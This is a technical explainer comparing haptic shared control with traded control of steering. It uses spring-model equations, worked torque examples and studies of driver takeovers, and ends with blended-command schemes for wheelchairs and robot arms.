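# Haptic and shared control as an alternative to handing control back and forth

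## What it means to share control instead of handing it over

In shared control, a person and an automatic system perform the same control task at the same time. In a car, this usually means the driver and the software both apply force to one steering wheel. The common alternative is traded control, in which either the person or the automation steers and control switches between them. Engineers have built both kinds for cars, aircraft, surgical robots and remotely operated machines. They disagree about which is safer while automation still makes mistakes that a person has to catch.

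Suppose automatic steering is keeping a car in its lane on a motorway, and a motorcycle pulls alongside on the left. The software misreads a worn lane marking, and the car begins to edge left without warning the driver.

Under traded control, the driver has been watching while the car steers. She has to see the drift, realize the car won't correct it, take hold of the wheel and turn it. Turning the wheel switches the automation off, so she has to do all the driving herself, mid-swerve and a few feet from a motorcycle. If she was looking at the radio when the drift began, she may react too late.

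Under shared control her hands are already on the wheel, and she feels it turn left under them. She holds it where it was. The car stays roughly on course and the system stays on. But the steering motor keeps pushing left until the software's error ends, so she has to press against it as she passes the motorcycle. She may also hesitate, because the car might have detected something on the right that she has missed. If her grip is loose, the wheel may carry her hands along.

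*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes a test-track study that Petermeijer and colleagues ran in 2022. The automation guided the car along a path that ran close past a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which turned the automation off and left them steering alone. Drivers with shared control corrected the path while the automation stayed on, and felt the wheel push back. Drivers generally preferred shared control, but they formed that preference on a closed track with a stationary obstacle, and it leaves open whether shared control would prevent more collisions.

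### Where the definition draws the line

The terms "sharing" and "trading" control come from research on undersea teleoperators, machines that a person operates from a distance. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described control as shared when person and computer work on the same task at the same time, and as traded when they work on it at different times. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020) recount in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* that the machine could share control either by relieving the person of part of the work or by extending what the person can do, as power steering does.

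That distinction depends only on timing, and researchers broadened the term considerably over the following decades. Sheridan later applied it to a person who supervises some variables while controlling others directly. Toshiyuki Inagaki, another researcher on human-machine systems, included the case where the driver steers and the car works the pedals. By the 2010s the phrase appeared in thousands of publications, many of which did not define it.

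Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, proposed a stricter definition. Person and robot must interact "congruently in a perception-action cycle", on a task that either could carry out alone under ideal circumstances. "Congruently" means at the same time and on the same task, which rules out both traded control and Inagaki's division of wheel and pedals. The perception-action cycle means that each party must both sense the situation and act on it. A lane-departure warning doesn't meet this requirement, because it beeps but leaves the steering to the driver. Neither does a decision aid that only recommends an action.

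Anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control don't count as shared control, because either party must be able to do the job alone and no driver can make corrections that fast. De Winter and colleagues give a more extreme example. Some military aircraft are aerodynamically unstable, and a pilot can fly them only because a computer makes rapid corrections throughout the flight. The pilot and computer are both active all the time, but they are not sharing a task, because the aircraft cannot fly if the computer fails.

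This last condition is imprecise. Abbink and colleagues include exoskeletons and robotic prostheses in the definition, although these help people do what their bodies otherwise could not, so much depends on what counts as "ideal circumstances". Automatic emergency braking is also hard to classify. De Winter and two colleagues class it as traded control that the car triggers, but one of them, Abbink, wants to leave it out of the comparison because it acts only at the last moment, beyond what a driver could manage. The classification matters because European rules already require emergency braking, and counting it as traded control improves traded control's record.

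Still, the strict definition helps determine which evidence is relevant. It excludes findings that stability control saves lives or that drivers hate warning chimes, which are not about shared control.

### Forces on one wheel, or commands mixed in software

In haptic shared control, one of two quite different designs that fit the definition, the driver and the automation both apply force to the same physical control ("haptic" refers to touch). *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) adds an important condition, that the position of that control remains the direct input to the machine, so the car goes wherever the steering wheel points. The driver feels the software's correction as a pull and can overrule it by pushing harder, provided the designers have kept the motor weaker than a person. How hard she must push depends on the level of haptic authority, meaning how stiffly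 the automation holds the wheel at its target angle.

With blended commands, software combines the driver's steering angle with its own and sends the result to the road wheels. The road wheels don't have to match the steering wheel's position, so the scheme suits vehicles without a fixed mechanical link between the two. Some experimental systems for heart surgery also blend commands. The robot adds the motion of the heartbeat to the surgeon's own movements, so the instrument keeps pace with the heart while the surgeon works on what looks like a still heart and feels only their own movements.

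The practical difference is who has final control of the car. Marcano and colleagues and Abbink and colleagues agree that blending gives it to the software, because however far the driver turns the wheel, the mixture of her input and the software's determines where the car goes. The 2018 paper also sets a design rule that each party should perceive directly how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting for the vehicle to respond. A blend with no feedback breaks that rule even though it meets the definition of shared control. Abbink and several of his co-authors develop haptic systems, so their preference for them is unsurprising, but the software's final control follows from how blending works.

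One car can also combine schemes. De Winter and colleagues describe a driver who has a guiding steering wheel but no help with speed, so steering is shared and speed is manual. If the car also has adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, steering is still shared but speed is traded. If an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot replaces the cruise control, both are shared. Steering and speed therefore have to be classified separately, and a result about steering does not necessarily apply to speed.

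### The takeover problem

Interest in sharing control comes largely from the problems with trading it. People are poor at supervising machines that seldom fail. Their attention drifts from the road, and they may lose mode awareness, which means knowing which automatic functions are active and what those functions will do. Control then returns at short notice, or with no notice if the failure is silent, and the driver has to work out what the traffic is doing while already steering through it. The moment when the driver resumes control is called the takeover.

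Pilots faced this problem before drivers did. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) quotes a question that pilots often asked of their autopilots, "What is it doing now?" It also describes what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation, that taking away the easy parts of a job makes the difficult parts harder. Airlines manage this with selected, heavily trained crews who usually have time to respond, but drivers lack both the training and the time.

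De Winter and colleagues cite one review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers resume control and another of 189 studies of takeover warnings. Simulator experiments have repeatedly found that some drivers do not resume control in time. Reaction time alone is a limited measure, though, because drivers can have their hands back on the wheel well before they understand why they need to take over.

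Drivers' attention doesn't always drift, either. The same paper cites experiments in which automation improved drivers' awareness of the traffic, probably because those with a reason to keep watching had more attention to spare once they stopped steering. Drivers also make far fewer mistakes when they get plenty of warning before taking over. In 2021 Mercedes-Benz described a system that gave ten seconds' notice, which was feasible because it worked only on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h.

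Abbink and colleagues accept that trading control may be better where a system can reliably identify, well in advance, every situation that needs a person, because the driver can then safely attend to something else. They recommend sharing control where conditions can change suddenly in ways the designers did not foresee. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often automation will detect its own limits in time.

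### What the automation levels leave out

Studies of takeovers usually describe cars by the levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE, which run from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. Levels 1 to 3 matter most here, and SAE (2022) sets out the driver's duties in a chart for the public. At Level 1 the car supports either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it supports both, but the driver must supervise constantly at both levels. At Level 3 the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the driver must take over when the car requests it. In an earlier summary, SAE calls this signal a "request to intervene" and defines it as notice that the driver should "promptly" begin or resume driving, but gives no time in seconds.

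The levels define who is responsible for what, but not how the driver and the car interact at the wheel. Two Level 2 cars can give the driver the same duties even if one has cooperative steering, meaning its lane centring stays on while the driver steers, and the other switches lane centring off at the first firm turn of the wheel. Those two cars would behave quite differently in the motorcycle case.

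Another mismatch is that SAE leaves lane-keeping assistance outside the levels because it intervenes only momentarily, while de Winter and colleagues treat the hands-on version as a basic form of haptic shared control already on sale. The levels also describe the role a driver is supposed to play, so someone who has stopped watching the road under Level 1 cruise control still counts as the driver. Four decades after the undersea report, Sheridan and Inagaki criticised the definition of Level 3. According to Flemisch, Abbink and Itoh, who introduced that critique in a journal's special issue, Sheridan and Inagaki identify risks for drivers and manufacturers in Level 3 and offer a method for designing the request to intervene.

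### The horse and its rider

The idea of steering by shared force is newer than the distinction between sharing and trading control. Abbink and colleagues suggest that Louis Rosenberg's "virtual fixtures" of 1993 may have been the first instance. These were simulated surfaces that stopped an operator's hand from straying, much as a ruler guides a pencil. Researchers at Delft University of Technology began work on a haptic accelerator pedal in the early 2000s. In 2005 Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie described a steering wheel with a moving fixture, in which a virtual spring pulls the wheel towards a "home" angle that shifts as the car's position in the lane changes.

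The field's best-known metaphor came from NASA's Langley Research Center. Flemisch and colleagues ask the reader to imagine cycling through a crowded park, unable to read a map without stopping. A policeman passes through the same crowd easily while looking at other things, because his horse avoids trees and people by itself. The reins and saddle let him feel what the horse is doing. He can direct it closely on a tight rein or let it pick the path on a loose one, and he can move between the two by changing his grip. Horse and rider both stay in the physical loop throughout, whereas conventional automation, in their comparison, resolves conflicts between human and machine by "either / or".

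The comparison was not entirely new. The paper acknowledges similar inspirations behind a 1990 mobile robot and a 1996 helicopter guidance system, and in the much older myth of Pegasus. Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues later proposed a similar design metaphor for highly automated aircraft.

De Winter replies that riding is difficult and dangerous. He quotes the design theorist Donald Norman, who popularised the metaphor, as saying that smooth riding "requires considerable skill", and cites statistics that may rank riding first among recreational activities for injuries. The injury figures are weak evidence because horses can bolt or throw their riders, which a steering wheel cannot do. His point about skill is stronger. Flemisch and colleagues had already acknowledged that riding takes substantial training and that horses need vigilance even on routine outings, but ordinary drivers get no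 such training with a new car.

The objection also misses that present-day advocates no longer offer the policeman's great advantage, which is that he can look away. Abbink states plainly that a driver who shares control cannot let go of the wheel and turn to something else. Loose-rein control with a distracted driver looks much like supervision and still has the takeover problem.

### Two claims to test

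Advocates claim that sharing control avoids abrupt takeovers because the driver never stops steering. They also expect a driver who feels the automation's corrections all along to learn its limits and notice sooner when it goes wrong. Critics claim that sharing control causes conflict and confusion. The wheel pushes back whenever the driver's intended path differs from the automation's, for instance when the driver starts a lane change that the software has not planned. When the paths match, the forces may be too faint to feel, and De Winter argues in a published debate with Abbink that the driver then cannot tell by touch whether the system is on.

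Advocates of shared control have acknowledged how much of their case was conjecture. In 2011, Abbink and colleagues found ample evidence of short-term gains in performance but little evidence about long-term effects such as overreliance or loss of skill. In 2018, Abbink and colleagues wrote that there was still no solid evidence that sharing control solves the problems of trading it. They attributed this to the experiments, including their own, which had mostly compared shared control with manual driving on the tasks the support was designed for. A fair test has to give shared and traded control the same underlying automation and include situations in which that automation is wrong.

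## Theory: how two agents' forces combine on one steering wheel

When the automation is wrong, what the driver feels depends on how her force and the motor's combine at the steering wheel. Designers can use simple mechanics to predict much of what she feels and to identify which parts they can adjust.

### Once around the loop

In the motorway example, cameras and other sensors measure where the car is in its lane and which way it points. The software compares this with its reference path, the path it steers towards, and calculates the wheel angle that would bring the car onto it. It then converts that angle into a torque, or turning force, for the motor on the steering column to apply. Abbink and colleagues treat the two calculations as separate design problems. A fully automatic car would need only the angle, which it could send straight to the road wheels. The torque matters only when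 a driver is also holding the steering wheel, because it determines how hard the driver has to push to steer differently.

An early lane-keeping system from their laboratory estimated how far the car would be in 0.7 seconds from a path that cut the curves slightly, as people do. The motor's force depended on that distance.

The driver runs a similar loop. She watches the road, has a path in mind, and moves her arms towards the wheel angle she thinks that path needs. When the motor pushes, her arms go along with the wheel if she stays relaxed. If she disagrees, she can stiffen her arms by tensing opposing muscles together, and her reflexes add to the resistance. She can also actively give way, which amplifies the motor's push. Part of this response happens before she has made any decision. Abbink and colleagues describe a simulator study of emergency swerves in which drivers responded at least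 100 milliseconds sooner with guiding forces than without, and they take this as a sign that the muscles were responding directly.

The wheel ends up at an angle that perhaps neither the driver nor the software chose, the car turns accordingly, and both agents sense the result. Forces travel through the wheel almost instantly, while an unwanted turn takes longer to change the car's position in the lane. Advocates expect drivers to notice errors early because of this difference in speed.

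### Two springs on one wheel

The simplest model treats driver and automation as two springs attached to the same wheel. Each spring has a target angle and a stiffness, and pulls harder the further the wheel is from its target. Write θh for the angle the driver (the human) intends and Kh for the stiffness of her arms, θa and Ka for the automation's target and stiffness, and θ for the actual angle of the wheel. Then:

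driver's torque = Kh · (θh − θ)

automation's torque = Ka · (θa − θ)

The wheel comes to rest where the two torques cancel. Setting their sum to zero and solving for θ gives

θ = (Kh·θh + Ka·θa) / (Kh + Ka)

which is an average of the two targets, weighted by stiffness. Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi (2020), in *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm*, use a fuller equation that reduces to this one when the wheel is still and the road exerts no torque on it. Ka is the level of haptic authority, and the designer sets it. The driver sets Kh herself, by gripping and tensing or by relaxing.

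In an invented example, the driver wants the wheel at 20° and the automation's target is straight ahead, at 0°. Her arms have a stiffness of 0.2 newton-metres (N·m) per degree, and the motor has a stiffness of 0.1. The wheel settles at (0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.3, or 13.3°. That is 6.7° short of her target, so she pulls with 0.2 × 6.7, or about 1.3 N·m, and the motor pulls back with the same torque, 0.1 × 13.3. On a wheel 38 cm across, she would feel about 7 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of 700 grams.

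With the same two targets, relaxing or tensing changes the outcome a great deal:

| Driver's arms | Stiffness (N·m per degree) | Wheel settles at | Torque she feels | Automation's share of total stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.05 | 6.7° | 0.67 N·m | 67% |
| Moderate | 0.2 | 13.3° | 1.33 N·m | 33% |
| Tense | 0.8 | 17.8° | 1.78 N·m | 11% |

By tensing her arms, the driver can turn the wheel most of the way to her target. However rigid her arms are, the torque cannot exceed Ka times the disagreement, here 2 N·m, so the designer's choice of Ka also caps the effort of overruling the system. This cap disappears if the automation stiffens in response. When both sides double their stiffness, the wheel stays at 13.3° and the torque between them doubles to 2.67 N·m.

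The average of two steering angles can also be worse than either one. If the driver steers 20° left around an obstacle while the automation steers 20° right with equal stiffness, the wheel stays at 0° and the car hits the obstacle. Izadi and colleagues observed this deadlock in a simulation with opposed targets and fixed stiffness, where the two commands cancelled and the wheel hardly moved.

When the two targets coincide, the springs exert no torque on each other, however stiff they are. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, simulated a driver who repeated the controller's steering movement five seconds late, so the two alternately agreed and conflicted. When they agreed, the level of haptic authority affected neither the wheel's angle nor the torques. This supports de Winter's complaint that a driver cannot always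 tell by touch whether the system is on.

Working systems can be much gentler than the example. Zwaan and colleagues used stiffnesses between 0.0085 N·m per degree, the simulated car's normal steering stiffness, and three times that, 0.0255 N·m per degree, the highest multiple before drivers reported dissatisfaction. Even at the upper setting, holding the wheel 20° from the automation's target takes about 0.5 N·m.

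### Tyres, damping and delay

A real wheel does not jump to its resting angle. The wheel, the motor and the driver's arms have mass, friction and muscle damp their movement, and the tyres push back through the steering linkage. With both targets held still, the fuller equation is

J·θ″ + B·θ′ + (Kh + Ka)·θ = Kh·θh + Ka·θa + τroad

where θ′ and θ″ are the wheel's speed and acceleration, J is the total inertia, B the total damping, and τroad the torque from the tyres. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, go further and model the wheel, the steering column and the motor as separate masses, with a slightly flexible torque sensor between wheel and column.

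The tyres normally push the wheel back towards the centre, which works like a third spring. The simulator wheel in *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts* (Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2018) had a centring stiffness of about 0.07 N·m per degree. Adding that stiffness to the example lowers the resting angle from 13.3° to 10.7°.

Inertia makes the wheel overshoot. With the inertia and damping that Zwaan and colleagues list for their simulator's wheel (0.3 N·m·s² and 2 N·m·s per radian), the wheel in the two-spring example would swing about 21% too far before settling at 13.3°. With a tense driver, it would swing about 44% too far. These figures ignore the damping that muscles add when they tense, so the overshoot would be smaller with an actual driver.

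Delay is more troublesome, because it can make a stable system oscillate. A motor that works from slightly old measurements keeps pushing for a moment after the wheel has passed its target, which adds energy to the swing. A short delay reduces the damping by the stiffness times the delay. A motor stiffness of 0.1 N·m per degree (5.7 per radian) and a delay of 50 milliseconds remove about 0.3 of the 2 units of damping in that simulator wheel. With four times the stiffness, the same delay removes more than half, so high authority requires fast sensors and motors.

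The slower loop, which runs through the car's movement, can also become unstable. If the driver is already correcting a drift by the right amount and the software corrects it too, the car comes back too sharply and crosses to the other side. If this happens repeatedly, the car weaves. A driver who feels the help and eases off avoids the problem, but a model in which the driver doesn't adapt can't predict whether she will. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) mentions an earlier lane-keeping design that guarantees stability for the whole loop. Such guarantees hold only for the driver behaviour that the model allows.

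### Four design choices

Changing Ka alone is a crude way to tune a steering wheel. In the older controller that Scholtens and colleagues used as their baseline, changing the path also changed the forces. *Four design choices for haptic shared control* (van Paassen, Boink and colleagues, 2017) sets out the four design choices architecture, which lets a designer adjust the path and the forces separately.

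Shared control starts with a reference path close to the one the driver would take anyway. Scholtens and colleagues recorded 16 drivers, averaged their paths and fitted a driver model to the average. The typical error was 4 cm in right-hand curves but 17 cm in left-hand ones, because the model could not reproduce how drivers kept slightly to one side of the lane and moved outwards before a curve. Errors like these matter because the motor pushes a driver off a good line whenever that line differs from the reference.

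Feedforward support supplies some of the torque that the coming curve will require, whether or not the car has strayed. Suppose the steering wheel has a centring stiffness of 0.0085 N·m per degree and a curve requires turning it 30°. Holding the wheel at that angle takes 0.255 N·m. At 80% support, the setting Zwaan and colleagues used, the motor supplies 0.204 N·m and the driver supplies the remaining 0.051 N·m. At 0%, the driver supplies all of the torque. At 100%, the car follows the reference path without the driver's help until something disturbs it.

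Feedback support corrects departures from the reference path. Zwaan and colleagues set its torque at 0.3 N·m for each metre of sideways error and 2 N·m for each radian of heading error. A car half a metre off the path and pointing 2° away from it would get a correction of about 0.22 N·m. Raising these values keeps the car closer to the path but makes the wheel push harder against a driver who has chosen a different one.

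The remaining choice is the level of haptic authority, which in this architecture is a spring around the steering angle that the other settings produce. The spring exerts a force when the driver holds the wheel at a different angle. Support determines how driver and motor divide the work when they agree, while authority determines whose angle prevails when they disagree. With only one spring, a designer has to make the wheel stiff to make it helpful. Separate settings allow strong support with weak authority, so the car can take a curve nearly unaided and still yield to a light push.

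Feedforward support seems to matter most. Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, found in simulations that it contributed more than the other settings to how well driver and automation steered together. In a driving simulator, acceptance rose and torque conflict fell by 70% as support increased to its full value. The paper also reports 81% less steering effort, which Huijsing (2022), in *Haptic steering support*, measured against manual driving. Much of that reduction follows from the design, because the motor supplies torque that the driver otherwise would. At full support the car takes curves by itself, so drivers who like that setting may like supervising the car with their hands on the wheel.

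### Authority that changes over time

Fixed stiffness is a compromise, because too much makes the automation hard to overrule and too little lets disturbances push the car off its path. In 2011, Abbink and colleagues found that none of the driver studies with fixed authority explained how the designers had chosen their forces. Most designers had apparently used trial and error.

The alternative is to let authority vary. Marcano and colleagues express authority as a number λ between 0 and 1, and the combined command is λ times the automation's command plus (1 − λ) times the driver's. Software that mixes the commands without a physical link can set λ directly. On a shared wheel, λ equals Ka / (Kh + Ka), the last column of the table above, so the designer only partly controls it, and the driver can change it at any moment by changing her grip.

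Some schemes use that grip as a signal. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues let eight operators adjust the guiding force by how tightly they held the control, partly as a manual override. A tight grip can be ambiguous, since a driver may clench the wheel because she wants the automation to yield or because she is frightened and could use its help. The horse-inspired aircraft controls of Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues use a clearer signal. According to Abbink and colleagues, a pilot switches the stick from its stiff setting to a softer one by maintaining a firm input.

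Authority can also rise with danger. Zwaan and colleagues tied it to the time left before the car would cross a lane line. The wheel has its normal stiffness when more than two seconds remain. Below that, the stiffness rises along part of a cosine curve, slowly at first. It has gained about 29% of the possible increase with one second left, and reaches its maximum at the line. One version stiffens the wheel in both directions, while another stiffens it only towards the nearer line so that steering back to safety stays easy. They chose this measure because an earlier design had tied stiffness to distance from the lane centre, and so resisted drivers who were content to be a little off-centre.

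In a simulator test with 14 drivers, both versions produced less conflict on a narrow road than a permanently stiff wheel did. But the time margins did not differ significantly between any of the controllers, including the permanently soft one, so the experiment gives no evidence that the extra stiffness made driving safer. The estimate of time to the line was erratic on the narrow road, which sometimes made the torque change abruptly.

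Danger can also be a reason to reduce stiffness. Abbink and colleagues describe a design for obstacles that appear in the automation's path when software cannot easily tell which side is better to pass on. The wheel softens around the angle that leads into the obstacle, and the driver chooses a side. In very urgent cases the stiffness there becomes negative, so the motor pushes the wheel away from that angle in whichever direction it has begun to move. The driver can still hold course by tensing her arms enough to keep the total stiffness positive. The design avoids a deadlock in which the driver and the motor act like two springs pulling towards opposite sides.

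A car could also use variable stiffness to return control gradually after a stretch of automated driving. The motor would hold the wheel firmly at first, then let go over a few seconds. Suppose the automation's stiffness falls steadily from 0.8 N·m per degree to zero over four seconds, while the driver pulls towards 20° with a stiffness of 0.2 N·m per degree. The wheel starts at 4°, reaches 6.7° after two seconds and 10° after three, then moves the remaining 10° in the last second. A steady fade in stiffness therefore still ends in something like an abrupt takeover. Fading λ steadily would spread the movement evenly, but the software would need an estimate of the driver's arm stiffness.

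### Predicting the driver

Predictive controllers calculate the automation's stiffness. Izadi and colleagues' version predicts two seconds ahead and finds the stiffness that keeps the combined torque close to the minimum for a safe manoeuvre and the driver and automation as close to agreement as possible. In their simulations, the automation's stiffness rose and fell with the driver's when both were steering the same way, and dropped when they were not. Izadi and Ghasemi extended the idea to cover situations where the automation softens to let the driver lead and others where it stiffens because the driver's steering is too weak to avoid an obstacle.

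All of this work is simulated, and Izadi and colleagues gave their controller the driver's intended angle and arm stiffness, which a real car would have to estimate. The wheel's torque sensor is not enough to estimate them, because a torque of 1.33 N·m at 13.3° fits both a driver with a stiffness of 0.2 who wants 20° and one with a stiffness of 0.4 who wants 16.7°. For future experiments, Izadi and colleagues planned to use grip force as a rough measure of stiffness and to have people follow a set path, so that the intended angle would be known.

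Game-theoretic models account for how the driver's best steering depends on the automation's, and vice versa. They give each party a cost function, such as distance from a preferred path plus effort. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can lower its own cost by changing its steering alone. In a Stackelberg game, one party leads and the other makes its best response. Wu and colleagues summarise lane-change designs of both types, including one in which the driver leads and the automation supports her intended path. These models are weakest in the driver's cost function, which designers have to guess or infer from her past steering.

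Wu and colleagues' own design is for drivers whose behaviour shifts unpredictably during a lane change. It shares control of speed rather than steering. The software adds acceleration to the driver's without putting any force on the pedal, so this is a case of blended commands. Their simulated driver switches at random between an easy state and a demanding one, and responds differently to gaps and speeds in each. They estimated the switching rates from recordings of a Californian motorway, and these rates imply that the driver spends about 22 seconds at a time in the easy state and 9 in the demanding one. The software has to estimate the current state and is sometimes wrong.

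Even so, the controller can provably prevent changes in the lead car's speed from growing by the time they reach the car behind. In 100 simulated runs, those changes were multiplied by 1.59 on average without assistance and by 0.86 with it. In one example, the lane change took 4.6 seconds instead of 7.5, while a gentler version that penalises intervention took 6.0 seconds. In a replay of a recorded lane change, though, the disturbance still doubled with the gentler version and grew slightly more without it.

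The proof concerns traffic stability and does not cover a shared steering wheel. Its driver model includes randomness and responds to gaps and speeds, but never to the fact that something else is changing the car's speed. That may be acceptable for a few seconds of merging, but it would poorly describe someone who can feel the wheel move in her hands.

### Switching off at a threshold

Many of these complications disappear if the automation switches off when the driver pushes hard enough, which is called traded control. In the spring model, suppose the automation holds the wheel at 0° with a stiffness of 0.4 N·m per degree and switches off at 3 N·m (these figures are also invented). A driver with a stiffness of 0.2 N·m per degree reaches that torque when she is pulling towards 22.5° and the wheel has moved only 7.5°. When the motor switches off, her arms carry the wheel most of the remaining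 15°, slowed only by the tyres and damping. She may have been pulling that far only because the wheel was resisting.

A threshold does have advantages. After the jump, the driver has full control without the automation resisting her, and she knows who is steering if she noticed the switch. A lower threshold would make the jump smaller, but a bump in the road or the weight of a hand could then turn the automation off by accident.

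Designers can also make the turn indicator switch support off, so that the wheel doesn't resist a lane change. Abbink and colleagues point out that drivers sometimes forget to indicate, and that once support is off, it stays off until the driver turns it back on. In their alternative, a sustained push makes the software change its reference path to the next lane, and the motor stays on to give the same kind of help there. To drivers, this felt like pushing the car over a small hill, which was lower if they had used the indicator.

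### Adaptation and intention

The equations treat the driver's stiffness as a given number, but people change it as they learn. A driver who comes to trust the system may relax her arms. If her stiffness drops from 0.2 to 0.05, the automation's share of authority doubles from a third to two-thirds with no change in settings, and its errors move the wheel much farther. She might equally learn to tense at the slightest push. The outcome is even harder to predict if the automation adapts to her at the same time. Only experiments long enough for habits to form could show what will happen, because simulations with a fixed or scripted driver leave out her adaptation.

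It is also unclear how much a driver can learn from the force she feels. A torque of 1.33 N·m might come from a soft motor with a distant target or a stiff motor with a close one, just as the software cannot separate the driver's intention from her grip. She can find out more by moving the wheel slightly and feeling how quickly the resistance grows, but she learns only what the motor is doing now. That is why the driver in the motorcycle example might hesitate to resist the push.

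Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues (2019), in *Complementing Haptic Shared Control with visual feedback for obstacle avoidance*, argue that steering forces convey what the automation is doing now but not what it will do in a few seconds. They added a display of the car's predicted path and the paths it could still take, and tested the combination with 26 drivers in a simulator. Compared with forces alone, the combination reduced steering activity on straight roads, and drivers rated it higher. The drivers also passed slightly closer to the obstacles, which could mean that they steered more precisely or that the display made them overconfident.

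## Theory and trials of blending commands in software

A driver who feels a shared steering wheel move can tighten her grip and take back some authority. With blended commands she can't, because software mixes her command with the automation's after it has left her hand. Most schemes use one rule:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_robot

Here u_human is the person's command, u_robot is the automation's, and u is the command the machine carries out. The weight α is the automation's share of authority, which was written as λ earlier.

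The user of a powered wheelchair might push the joystick for a left turn of 30° per second while obstacle-avoidance software commands a right turn of 10° per second. If α, the software's weight, is 0.25, the chair turns left at 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 10, or 20° per second. For a robot arm, the rule applies to each direction of movement and rotation. A steer-by-wire car, which has no fixed mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, can blend steering angles in the same way.

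*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) cites eight wheelchair papers that use this rule. Designers have set the weights by various rules of thumb, based on factors such as the smoothness of the ride, how reliable the user seems, or the software's confidence in its own path.

### Setting α from a guess about the goal

Robot arms are awkward to operate from a distance. The arm may move in six or seven independent ways while the joystick moves in two or three, and the operator often sees the scene only on a screen. If software could guess which object they were reaching for, it could supply the precise movement. Roboticists call this kind of help shared autonomy.

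Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, split the problem into prediction and arbitration. Prediction estimates the person's goal from their movements so far, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers purpose from behaviour. If a movement is an efficient way to reach a box but a roundabout way to reach a bottle, the box becomes more probable. Arbitration then sets α. Many older schemes amount to particular choices of α. For example, a robot that takes over once the hand is close to its target has an α that jumps from 0 to 1, so the formula also covers traded control.

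Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, used a simple measure of confidence in the guess:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance from the person's arm position to the predicted target and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If D were 80 cm, a hand 60 cm from the bottle would give a confidence of 0.25, and a hand 20 cm away would give 0.75. They turned confidence into α in two ways. A timid setting raised α with confidence but stopped at a ceiling, so the robot never took over completely. An aggressive setting gave the robot full control as soon as confidence passed a threshold. The measure has an obvious weakness, which is that a hand passing the bottle on its way to the box also raises confidence in the bottle.

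*Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) gives the fullest account of the user study. Eight students steered a two-armed robot called HERB by moving their own arms in front of a tracking camera. Each trial had two objects on the table, and the student had to grasp the farther one. In half the trials, the researchers gave the robot the correct target. In the other half, the robot treated the nearer object as the target until the student's arm moved closer to the correct one. Half the targets were easy to reach, and half were at the limit of what the interface allowed.

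Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong guess by the robot added 30.1 seconds, and a hard target added 22.9. The aggressive setting was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but only because the robot was wrong half the time. Dragan and colleagues calculated that this setting would be faster if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases. The 19.4-second and 16% figures together imply that the aggressive setting added roughly 48 seconds when the guess was wrong and saved about 9 when it was right.

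The 16% would be different for another robot or task, since it depends on how long a mistake takes to undo. It comes from eight students, so it is a rough estimate even for this robot and task. The imbalance behind it probably applies to other robots and tasks too, because the user has to steer a robot all the way back after it has taken full control of a wrong movement.

People can also make their intentions easier for a robot to predict. Dragan and colleagues showed four new users what the robot was predicting and let them practise exaggerating their movements to the left or right. On a scale from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right), the average prediction score rose from 0.19 to 0.27. With another four users and a simulated robot whose arm moved like a human arm, it rose from 0.21 to 0.42. Most of the benefit therefore depended on an interface that let people make the exaggerated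 movement.

### Two safe paths and an unsafe average

Even when the software has guessed the goal correctly, it may choose a different way of getting there. Suppose a wheelchair is approaching a pillar. The user means to pass with the centre of the chair 1 metre to the left of the pillar's centre, and the software plans to pass 1 metre to the right. Counting right as positive, the blended path lies at

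(1 − α)·(−1) + α·(1) = 2α − 1

An equal mix puts the chair at 0, straight into the pillar. Two equally stiff springs produce the same deadlock on a steering wheel. If the centres of the chair and the pillar have to stay at least 0.7 metres apart, the chair hits the pillar for every α between 0.15 and 0.85. Both plans were safe, but a mixture of them is safe only if one party has at least 85% of the authority.

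A real system blends commands from moment to moment rather than whole paths, so the user would see the pillar coming and steer harder. But the software would also correct harder, and she cannot know how much steering is enough.

Trautman attributes the problem to the order of the steps. The software picks its single best path without considering the user, then averages it with her command. By then it has discarded the other safe paths, including the one she prefers. Designers can try to fix this by adjusting α, but in the pillar example a low α gives the user no help and a high one overrides a good choice.

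His alternative is to choose the person's path, the machine's path and the paths of any people nearby jointly. The score for each combination multiplies how likely the person is to intend her path, how safe and efficient the machine's path is, and how closely the two agree. Suppose the software rates the right-hand path at 0.6 and the left-hand one at 0.4, and agreement falls off along a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre. If the user's path matches the left-hand one and is 2 metres from the right-hand one, the right-hand path's score shrinks by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. The left-hand path then wins by about 2,000 to 1 and the chair goes left, although the software alone would have gone right.

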